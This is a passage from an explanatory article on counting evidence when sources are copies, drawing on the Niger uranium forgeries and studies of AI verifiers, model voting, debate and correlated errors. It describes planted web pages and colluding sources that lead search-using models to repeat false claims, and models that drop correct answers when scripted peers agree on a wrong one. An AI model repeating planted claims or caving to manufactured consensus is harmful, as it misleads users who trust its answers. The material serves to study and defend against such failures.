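| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65% |

The formula is close, though slightly generous in the middle. Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the third report.

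In practice, the hard part is finding $\rho$. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) explains what $\rho$ means in the simplest case, where several readers each draw a number from the same imperfect document. If the readers' own mistakes are independent, $\rho$ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document. If the readers also tend to make the same mistakes, $\rho$ is higher and the ceiling is lower.

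Bara measured both effects with a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three other figures. The memos were slightly wrong. With one report per company, a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time did so 94% of the time. When Bara pooled 32 reports on the same memo as if they were independent, the range became much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time.

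Allowing for the shared memo raised this to 85% or more, but some overconfidence remained because the model kept misreading a given memo in similar ways. The correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72. Combining that with the error in the memos gives a $\rho$ of about 0.81, so the 32 reports were worth only about 1.2 independent ones. When Bara instead pooled 16 reports from 16 separate memos as independent, 93% of the ranges contained the truth. The first test therefore went wrong because it treated related reports as independent, not because it used many reports.

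### When a report adds nothing

Bara calls a report that adds no information an *epistemic Sybil*. The name comes from computer security, where a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown fact, $R$ the reports already in hand and $Z$ a new one. The new report is an epistemic Sybil if

$$I(\Theta;Z\mid R)=0.$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, reading $Z$ would reduce the uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already has $R$. When it is zero, reading $Z$ should not change that person's probability.

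Whether a source is an epistemic Sybil depends on what the reader already knows. A summary of an article adds nothing for someone who has read the article carefully, but it may add a lot for someone who hasn't. The wording and the author don't matter, so a fresh translation with a new byline can be an epistemic Sybil. Epistemic Sybils can also arise without bad intent. For example, if two sub-agents in Anthropic's research system read the same page and report separately, the system itself makes one source look like two.

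Bara gives the example of two groups of three analysts who all predict that a company will default. In the first group, one analyst has studied the audited accounts, another has payment data from the company's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second group, all three have read the same credit-rating report and written different arguments based on it. Both groups produce three predictions, perhaps with equal confidence, but the second group's predictions can't contain more information about the company than the report, unless the analysts also know something relevant from elsewhere.

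No method can always tell these situations apart from the reports alone. Bara proves this with a claim that starts at 50% and two reports that are each right 70% of the time. If both say yes, the correct probability is 70% when the second copied the first and about 84.5% when they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only their content and accuracy must give the same answer. The best compromise is about 77%, which is wrong by about seven percentage points either way, and doing better requires knowing where the reports came from.

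### The Niger uranium forgeries

Intelligence agencies and journalists call it *circular reporting* when one source's information arrives by several routes and seems to confirm itself. A well-known case began in October 2001, when the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report in February 2002 supposedly gave the text of the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, both reports came from one foreign intelligence service, widely believed to be Italy's.

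The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency described the sale a week after the second CIA report, and the CIA issued a third report in March. In September the British government published a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, which President Bush repeated in January 2003. *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, in the Los Angeles Times, concluded that the seemingly independent intelligence reports drew on the same set of forged documents. A US official told the newspaper that the same bad information had arrived by different routes. Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy, had been trying to sell the documents to Western agencies.

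Analysts also noticed that the text of the agreement matched earlier intelligence about a trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican in 1999. Iraqi officials did visit Niger that year. But a forger who had heard of the trip would have included it, so the match was not much more likely if the agreement was real than if it was forged, and it was little evidence of a sale.

Some people did trace the reports. In mid-2002 the CIA asked French intelligence about a reported sale of 500 tons of uranium after a 1999 meeting. The French recognized the details from papers Martino had offered them earlier that year, which their technicians had already concluded were forgeries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* describes a State Department analyst who saw the uranium papers together with an absurd document about Iraq and Iran joining a military campaign against the world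 powers. The papers came from the same source and looked alike, so the analyst thought they were all probably suspect.

The CIA was slower to examine the documents. The US Embassy in Rome had received copies from an Italian journalist in October 2002, and a Senate committee later criticized the CIA for not obtaining and examining them until well after they became available, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, got its copies in February 2003. A few days later, Jacques Baute, who ran its Iraq inspections office, looked up one reference on Google. A letter dated 2000 from Niger's president cited the constitution of 1965, but a newspaper article showed that Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. Baute's team then found many other wrong names, dates and titles. On 7 March, two weeks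 before the invasion of Iraq began, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

Britain never withdrew its claim. Washington Examiner's *More Distortion on Iraq & Niger* quotes an official British review, which called the claim "well-founded" because Britain had intelligence from several different sources about the purpose of the 1999 visit. That claim is weaker than saying a sale was signed, and it could be true even though the documents were fake. British officials said they hadn't seen the forgeries until March 2003. But Britain refused to show the underlying intelligence to the CIA or the IAEA, so neither could check whether the sources had separate origins. After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium after 1991.

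### How much news is copied

News reports often share a single origin, usually for innocent reasons. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only 28% of the full collection and so missed many of the near-copies.

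They then classified 150 of the matching pairs. Of these, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, eight reproduced a press release and one was an article that another site had republished. The remaining 27 were errors caused by shared text such as login pages. Removing such text eliminated nearly all the errors and left the overall share at 18.9%.

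This method misses reworded copies. It detected 92% of articles that were missing their agency credit, first line and final third, which are cuts newspapers often make to agency stories. But it detected none of the 600 rewrites that three language models produced when the researchers asked for the same story in different words.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing facts instead of phrases. Their second test counts how many of the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article are missing from the earlier one. If fewer than 40% are new, the test treats the later article as a copy. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent articles about the same events. The test caught fewer rewrites when the researchers told the model to add a few invented details.

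However, human journalists usually add names and figures of their own when they rework an agency story or press release, and the test recognized only 17% of such articles. Some of these may deserve partial credit, since a new figure can be new evidence. But a profile of a company's chief executive can also add names without adding evidence for a claim in the company's press release.

Similar wording can also mislead in the other direction, because independent reports may sound alike. Bara tested this by changing only the style of the explanations that accompanied a set of estimates. A program that grouped the reports by similarity found about 1.4 more groups when the styles differed, but only 0.04 more when the true number of sources rose from one to four. The experiment shows how completely style can hide where reports come from, though the styles were artificial, so ordinary reports might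 be easier to sort.

### Do language models count copies as evidence?

Metales and colleagues also tested whether copies change the verdict of a *verifier*, meaning a person, program or model that checks a claim. They used four language models as verifiers and 80 false claims about invented people, so the models' training could not have supplied the answers. The models answered "true" or "false" under four conditions: with one report of the claim, with three identical reports from different invented outlets, with three reports worded differently, and with three identical reports plus a note saying that all three were reprints of one wire story.

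| Verifier | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

*Share of false claims accepted as true.*

The two small models treated copies as strong confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. The number of outlets mattered a great deal. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate. The small rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from one report to three copies could be due to chance.

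Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report, but none after three reports with the note. Three copies of one story are no stronger evidence than the story itself, so it should have accepted about 64% in both cases. It also rejected true claims about invented people. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning. When "unsure" was an available answer, it chose that for every claim with a note.

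These are small or older models, and stronger ones might do better. The verifiers also had only a few short reports to work from. In a real case, they could consider an outlet's reputation, look for more detail or search again.

### Removing copies before a model reads them

If a model counts copies as separate sources, removing them first may help. Metales and colleagues built a system that sorts incoming reports into groups of apparent copies and shows a verifier only the earliest report from each group. The verifier then decides which claims a second model should learn from the news. In their most realistic test, they inserted true and false claims into about 15,000 real articles and used both copy detectors.

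| | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False claims spread by AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| The same, with invented details added | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False claims from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

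*Share of claims accepted.*

Removing copies blocked most of the false claims that spread by copying. The result for reprints is somewhat inflated, because the researchers found those groups of articles with the same detector they were testing. The results for rewrites don't have this problem.

The drawback was that the models accepted fewer true claims, by about two percentage points for phi4 and ten for Llama. Llama's drop was larger because it had also accepted many true claims on the basis of repetition. Both models accepted half of the true claims or fewer to begin with, so this system would be a poor way to learn the news even without a deceiver.

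Removing copied reports failed entirely in the collusion test, where two separate outlets coordinated on the same false claim without copying each other's text. A fixed rule that accepted any claim reported by two apparently separate groups let through 99% of these false claims and blocked half of the true ones, many of which only one group had reported.

A deceiver can also benefit from sending many copies when the detector is imperfect. If the detector recognizes 92% of copies and misses the rest at random, there is a 57% chance that it will mistake at least one of ten copies for a new source ($1-0.92^{10}$), and sending more copies raises that chance. In the researchers' test of 20 sets of ten plain rewrites, however, the second detector's misses were concentrated in a few sets. It missed at least one copy in only 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected from random misses at the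 same overall rate. All of these rewrites came from one model, so another might produce more evenly spread misses.

### When counting each source once makes things worse

Telling a model to count each source once can make it discard real evidence, as Shao and colleagues found when they tested this instruction on newer models. They created 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that made three reports each. The prompt gave the accuracy of the reports, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability for every puzzle.

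Without further instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two puzzles. The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed this instruction in every case, and their answers became worse whenever the later reports contained new information. The harm was greatest when reports with the same source label had independent errors. The answers were then typically off by about 21 percentage points, because the instruction excluded four of the six reports. The instruction did no harm when each source's later reports only repeated its first.

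The instruction sometimes helped less accurate models. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount agreeing reports. When each source only repeated itself, the instruction reduced the model's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports were independent, it increased the error from about 12 points to 21. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction but still improved slightly in the independent case, because its original answers had stayed too close to the starting probability and the instruction happened to move them in the right direction. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) likewise found that the same evidence can improve a weaker model's answers and harm a stronger one's.

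A gentler instruction was safer. It told the models that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may still add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, though it helped Haiku much less with pure repeats. Another option is to count the majority of each source's reports as that source's one vote. When the reports are independent, the calculated error of this rule is less than half that of using only the earliest report.

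These results are consistent with the experiment with copied news, because Metales and colleagues removed text that added almost nothing, while Shao and colleagues' instruction also removed new observations that shared a label. The puzzles also gave the models exact figures for dependence, which nobody has when reading the web. When the researchers replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus and Sol matched the fully informed answer in fewer than half of the puzzles. No report in these puzzles came from a deceiver. The near-perfect scores show that the two models can weigh dependent evidence when given exact figures for the dependence, but they don't show how well the models can discover it themselves.

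### Two papers about one trial

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which the model has information about how sources depend on each other but isn't told to use it. A single clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of one group of patients. Each paper can contain something new, but all of them depend on the same patients and the same random assignment to treatments, so if chance favored the drug in that trial, the error affects every paper.

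One of their examples concerns erenumab, a migraine drug. The researchers gave the models the main report of a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of the same trial, and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. When they asked which paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE all ten times. In a separate conversation, they gave it the two STRIVE papers and asked how well the evidence supported the claim. All five times, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration.

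GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with two other drugs, again after identifying the independent trial correctly every time. It answered correctly in all 45 control tests that contained an exact repeat or added nothing new, and it recognized the repeats as duplicates. It made the mistake when the second paper covered the same patients under a different title and with different results.

In two further sets of papers, about HIV treatment and lung cancer, GPT-5.5 wrongly counted the second paper in four out of five attempts. It stopped making this mistake when the researchers supplied study identifiers and told it to combine the evidence by trial, and it still gave full credit to the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the mistake every time.

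The direct tests of this mistake covered only five medical topics, and the five attempts on each repeated the same question, so they don't establish how common the mistake is. GPT-5.5 is also older than the two models that did so well on Shao and colleagues' puzzles. Those puzzles stated that certain reports shared a source and how much that mattered, whereas GPT-5.5 had to notice the shared source itself in the medical question. A person using an AI system for research may therefore get a better result by asking which studies the papers report before asking how strong the evidence is. Reviewers who follow the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical studies, similarly link all the reports of a study and keep the useful information from each.

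### Tracing reports to their origins

The same approach works for most claims people see online. It takes time, so it makes sense mainly when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

1. **Write down the exact claim.** Several pages may agree that a meeting took place while only one says what the participants agreed to. The number of sources for the first statement has no bearing on the second.
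2. **Follow each report back as far as possible.** Agency credits, links and phrases such as "according to" often identify an earlier source. For medical papers, the trial's registration number is the clearest sign of a common origin. The outlets' owners and the times of publication can help too, since copies often appear within hours of the original.
3. **Look for shared peculiarities where the trail ends.** Two honest reports will share many true details, because both describe the same event. They are much less likely to share a misspelled name, a wrong date or an unusual phrase unless one copied the other or both used the same source. French intelligence connected the CIA's questions to Martino's papers through their matching details.
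4. **Group the reports by origin and ask what each one adds.** Another witness, document or measurement is new evidence. A new headline, summary or translation usually isn't. A report that repeats an agency story but also quotes a second witness belongs partly to the agency's group and partly to a new one.
5. **Ask how the reports could exist if the claim were false.** The answer might be an honest mistake at one origin, or somebody with something to gain who could have created several origins. If one person could plausibly have produced everything, the next step should be to find evidence beyond that person's reach, as Baute did with the date of Niger's constitution.
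6. **Calculate with more than one assumption.** If it remains unclear whether two groups are independent, work out the answer both ways.

Suppose a reader finds six pages saying that a company has recalled a battery. Four reprint one agency story, the fifth draws on an interview with a shop manager who had received the recall notice, and the sixth cites an unnamed employee. As before, the claim starts at 20%, and each independent report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Treating all six pages as independent would give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the claim is true. Grouping the pages by origin leaves three independent reports and a probability of 94%. If the unnamed employee was also the agency's source, there are only two origins and the probability is 80%.

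The difference between 80% and 94% probably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to stop using the battery. A shop deciding whether to destroy its stock might need to be surer, in which case it should contact the manufacturer or look for an official recall notice instead of collecting more articles.

Tracing two reports to their sources can reveal a shared origin, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the reports are independent. Bara points out that separate datasets may describe the same population, that documents can rely on a source nobody recorded, and that people who want to look independent have a reason to hide their connections. Failing to find a link is stronger evidence of independence when the reader has searched hard and a link would have been difficult to hide.

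## Does asking a second AI model help?

Asking a second AI model helps when its mistakes differ from the first model's. If two models give contradictory answers, at least one is wrong, and finding that out takes little effort. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies often make the same mistake.

People use extra answers in four ways, and each detects different errors.

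| Practice | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | Guesses and slips that change from one attempt to the next | Any error the model repeats every time |
| Asking a different model | Errors that only one of the models makes | Misconceptions and gaps in knowledge that both have |
| Having models discuss | Facts and arguments that one of them overlooked | Errors that most of them make, which can spread to a model that was right |
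| Having one model judge another | Mistakes the judge can recognize | Mistakes the judge would make itself |

### The ideal case

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.512+0.384=0.896.$$

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such models, the figure rises to 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet described the general result in 1785. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

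If the three models always err together, the second and third votes only repeat the first, and the majority is right 80% of the time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a case in between, where all the models fail together on some questions and independently on the rest. Suppose they fail together on 10% of questions, and each also fails on one in nine of the others, so each is still right 80% of the time. A vote of three is then right 86.9% of the time, an improvement most of the way to what fully independent models would achieve. But however many models vote, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time.

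### Asking the same model again

A model's answers vary because it chooses words partly at random. Asking the same question many times and keeping the most common answer is known as *self-consistency*. This often improves accuracy, but the amount of agreement is an imperfect measure of confidence.

Ding (2026) tested that idea in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using data from 53 participants in a graduate course who asked a model each question 50 times. The questions were competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Answers with more agreement were more often right, but the relationship was weak.

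Self-agreement failed most clearly as a sign of accuracy in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, but that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model was wrong in 52% of all the science cases, so strong self-agreement made an error only slightly less likely.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content under every ordering for only 35% of 48 questions. Changing the order or wording when asking again can therefore expose answers that repeating the same prompt would not.

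Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, and most of them reason before answering. Reasoning lowered GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Self-agreement can also save money. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as a consensus appeared would use 60% fewer attempts with no increase in errors.

### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

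Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did accurate models with no obvious connection. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding used a stricter baseline that accounted for how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected under this baseline. The overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

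Faulty answer keys may account for some of these shared mistakes. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same error. Accurate models make few real errors, so a faulty key would affect their results most. This could explain part of the correlation that Kim and colleagues found among the best models, though probably not a 60% rate across all pairs.

### Why a vote can lose to one model

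In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In both studies, voting had little or no advantage over the best single model.

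| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence relations, first set (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations, second set (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Shared errors are only part of the reason, because weak models can also outvote a strong one. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models. On average, a group's vote was less accurate than its best member by about 2 percentage points on an easier set of questions and 10 on a harder one. But among models of similar quality, three different models did about 2.7 points better than three attempts by the best one.

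A person who can't tell in advance which model is best may still gain from a vote. The Colombian vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. In Kohli's tests, the best judge changed from Qwen3-32B on the first set to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time ($1-0.75^{15}$). Manrique and colleagues therefore overstate what the models know when they conclude from the 98.4% figure that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them.

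Chen asked models 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when given options, but all the models failed on ten questions when the options were removed. In a larger group, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

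Judging by the correlations between pairs of models, all 67 should have failed together on only about 2% of the problems. But pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. Anyone who relies on a panel of models should test how often they all fail at once.

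### How much is a unanimous panel worth?

Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items in the first set and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of sources.

In this test, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, so some of the panel's errors may be reasonable readings. The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

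A panel can be useful even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used a panel of 21 judges that was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

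### When two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it *false agreement* when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table shows the resulting overlap when one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%.

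| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

The correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured averaged between 0.25 and 0.3 for the models' stated answers, and slightly more for verdicts the researchers read from the models' internal activity. At that level, a second model can still expose about half of the better model's errors.

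Using a second model from another family did little to reduce false agreement. With one method of reading internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% between different pairs of models, so choosing an accurate second model matters more than choosing one from a different family.

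In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. These tests paired each false claim with a true one, so the share would be lower where false claims are rarer.

The pairs also let a person check for shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a person can ask each model, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses models that accept the false statement and reject the true one, since their answers are consistent. A model that has read a planted page would probably make that kind of error, because it would accept the page's claim and reject the opposite.

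### Disagreement as a warning

The case for a second model is strongest when the first is confident and wrong. Gorbett and Jana tested this with seven small models in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026). They had one model answer a question, then used another to calculate how improbable the answer's words were. In one example, the first model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second gave that year a low probability.

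Each warning signal was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the signal based on the second model's probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the signal based on the first model's own uncertainty.

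The next table compares other signals, using only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points.

| Warning signal | MMLU | Trivia, without documents | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second model says the answer is wrong | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The second model gives the answer a low probability | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The second model gives a different answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
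| The first model's answers vary over ten attempts | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing two separate answers worked well, especially in mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible and two models rarely give the same one by chance. On trivia, asking the first model ten times worked about as well as asking another model once.

The signal fails when both models have the same knowledge gap. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia, the second model's probabilities scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On MMLU, however, similar-sized models from different families were no worse at checking each other than much stronger models were.

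### One model as judge

For the first row of that table, the researchers showed the second model an answer and asked whether it was right. Its response was close to useless on two of the three tests. When the second model answered the question itself, comparing the two answers was informative on all three. All of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones are probably better judges. Still, it seems sensible to have a checker answer the question before it sees the other model's answer, and a designer can enforce this by withholding that answer until the checker has given its own.

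Judges also favor answers that resemble their own. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The scores of more accurate models were too low, because the judge marked right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

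This problem is smaller when the judge can check an answer against something other than its own knowledge, such as the page a sentence cites or the result of running a piece of code.

### How discussion can manufacture consensus

Models in a discussion see each other's answers, so their final votes are no longer independent. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 400 questions it could answer correctly on its own. They then showed it three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer. It switched to that answer on 76% of the questions.

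Much of the effect came from being told that all three models agreed. In a version without the models' names, the arguments alone changed 36% of answers, and adding a sentence saying they all agreed raised this to 81%. Only 5% of answers changed when one of the three named models argued for the right answer instead.

In 10 of 12 comparisons, models gave in at least as often without RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as with it. Many researchers had blamed this behavior on RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings and can reward agreeing with the user.

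In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found that models differ widely in how often they abandon a correct answer after three scripted companions all give the same wrong one. Qwen3.5-4B went along with the companions 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%.

The researchers also looked for signs of the original answer inside models that had given in. In one question, the model had to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The companions said Rome, and nobody mentioned Spain. The researchers decoded the model's internal activity to test whether it still represented Spain while answering Rome. The original country or city was clearly more detectable than an unrelated one in three of the four models, and in all four when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer.

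This doesn't prove that the models privately believed their first answer, but it does mean that final agreement can conceal a conflict. Hiding the earlier answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%. Anyone who uses discussion as a check should therefore record each model's answer beforehand and investigate any later changes.

Both experiments used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so they can't show how often discussion corrects an error. They also used scripted companions and small or medium-sized models, so the rates they found may be quite different in a real debate between stronger models.

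### Looking for evidence against a unanimous answer

When every answer is the same, counting votes adds no information. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested another approach with a medical question-answering system that asks one model, Qwen3-8B, the same question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched immediately in 746 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

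For each unanimous answer, the researchers did the following:

1. They asked the model to write search queries that might support a different answer or contradict its own.
2. They retrieved documents from a medical library with those queries.
3. They had the model answer eight more times with the documents in view, and checked whether most of the new answers still matched the original.

Across three sets of questions, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right answers. The documents caused most of these changes. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

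The test is weaker than these rates suggest because most unanimous answers are already right. At these rates, the search would overturn 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA and 21 to 36 of the 646 right ones. An overturned answer is worth checking, but the new answer may well be worse. An answer that survives the search is only slightly more likely to be right, since about 11% or 12% of the surviving answers would still be wrong.

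Wang and colleagues made the search more useful by combining two measures into a score: how many of the eight new answers matched the original, and whether the model's original explanations supported one another. They used this score to decide which questions the system should answer and which it should pass to a clinician (*abstention*). At one setting, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%.

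The same approach can help outside medicine. A person checking the supposed Instamart phone number could ask a model to look for evidence that Instamart has no phone line, rather than for more pages that list the number. Models seldom do this unless asked, as the shopping tests with invented brands showed. On the open web, though, a deceiver can also plant counter-evidence, and a data void may contain no accurate page.

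### Different models reading the same planted page

Most of the studies of correlated errors tested models without web access, so they measured mistakes that came from training or reasoning. Web search adds another cause of shared errors, because models from three companies can all repeat a false claim if they read the same page, even if their training is quite different.

For the nonexistent supplement, planted text appeared in about 20% of searches, and a model that read it repeated the false claim about half the time. If the rates were exactly 20% and one half, a single model would repeat the claim in 10% of searches. Three models using the same search results would all see the text in the same 20% of cases. If each then decided independently whether to believe it, at least two would repeat the claim in half of those cases, so a majority vote would also fail 10% of the time.

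If the three models search separately, and finding the text in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in another, each still repeats the claim in 10% of cases. But the chance that at least two repeat it is 2.8% ($3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3$). In both examples the models are equally likely to repeat the claim when they find the text, so the improvement comes entirely from their reading different material.

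When every model has read the same page, a majority vote makes the more common response even more likely. If three models each independently have a 30% chance of accepting the page's claim, the majority will repeat it 22% of the time, but if the chance is 70%, that rises to 78%. Real models would probably gain less from voting than the first figure suggests, because when one model accepts a claim, the others are more likely to accept it too.

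A second model is therefore more useful if it gets different evidence or a different task. It could search an official register while the first searches the web. Or it could assess whether a suspicious page is misleading, since models have recognized misleading documents in separate checks and still repeated the documents' conclusions in reports. It could also answer without web access, which keeps the planted page out but limits it to what it learned in training. That might be enough to question a claim about a historical event, but not to check a phone number that changed last week.

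## What do an AI answer's citations show?

A citation gives the reader a place to check a claim. How much it proves depends on whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is a credible source, and whether the claim is true. An answer can pass any of the first three tests and still fail the next one.

- **The page exists but doesn't support the claim.** A parent asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. The example comes from a medical audit by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), *Does the Citation Matter?*
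- **The page supports the claim but isn't credible.** The forum comments about Instamart contained exactly the phone number that the assistant repeated, but a scammer had written them.
- **The page is credible but the claim is false.** Before October 2026, an answer that the NIST seeds came from a hashed joke could have cited well-informed cryptographers, who were passing on a mistaken recollection.

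A claim can also be true when its citation is bad. If an assistant gives the right boiling point of water but links to a page that won't open, the answer is still right, but the reader has no evidence for it yet.

### How automated checking works

Checking every citation by hand is slow, so researchers use programs that work in four steps:

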